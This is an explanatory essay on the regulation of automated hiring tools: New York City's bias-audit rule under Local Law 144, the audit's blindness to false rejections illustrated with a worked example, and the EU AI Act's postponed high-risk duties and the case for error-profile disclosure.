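New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools at least once a year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out what the auditor must calculate. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must publish a summary of the audit. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page.

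The audit doesn't test for false rejections. If the haulage firm's 400 applicants are 240 men and 160 women, and its filter passes 30 men and 20 women, both groups have a selection rate of 12.5% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. The ratio would be the same if none of the 50 people who passed could do the job. The audit also has no category for former soldiers or people with career breaks.

It could also miss racial disparities. The rule lets auditors combine data from several employers, and its worked example does so. Bommasani and colleagues criticise this and want auditors to examine each position separately. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research which found that the law has had less effect because employers can decide for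 themselves whether it covers them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

The European Union's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. An amending law has postponed the Act's duties for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Suppliers will then have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, declare how accurate their systems are and monitor them in use. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems.

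The accuracy duty comes closer to testing for false rejections than anything in New York's rule. But the Act doesn't specifically require anyone to follow up rejected candidates, and a supplier could report high accuracy at predicting who was hired. Cofone and Strandburg would require disclosure of error profiles for decisions in which society has a significant interest. To complete an error profile properly, an employer would have to assess some of the people its filter rejected.
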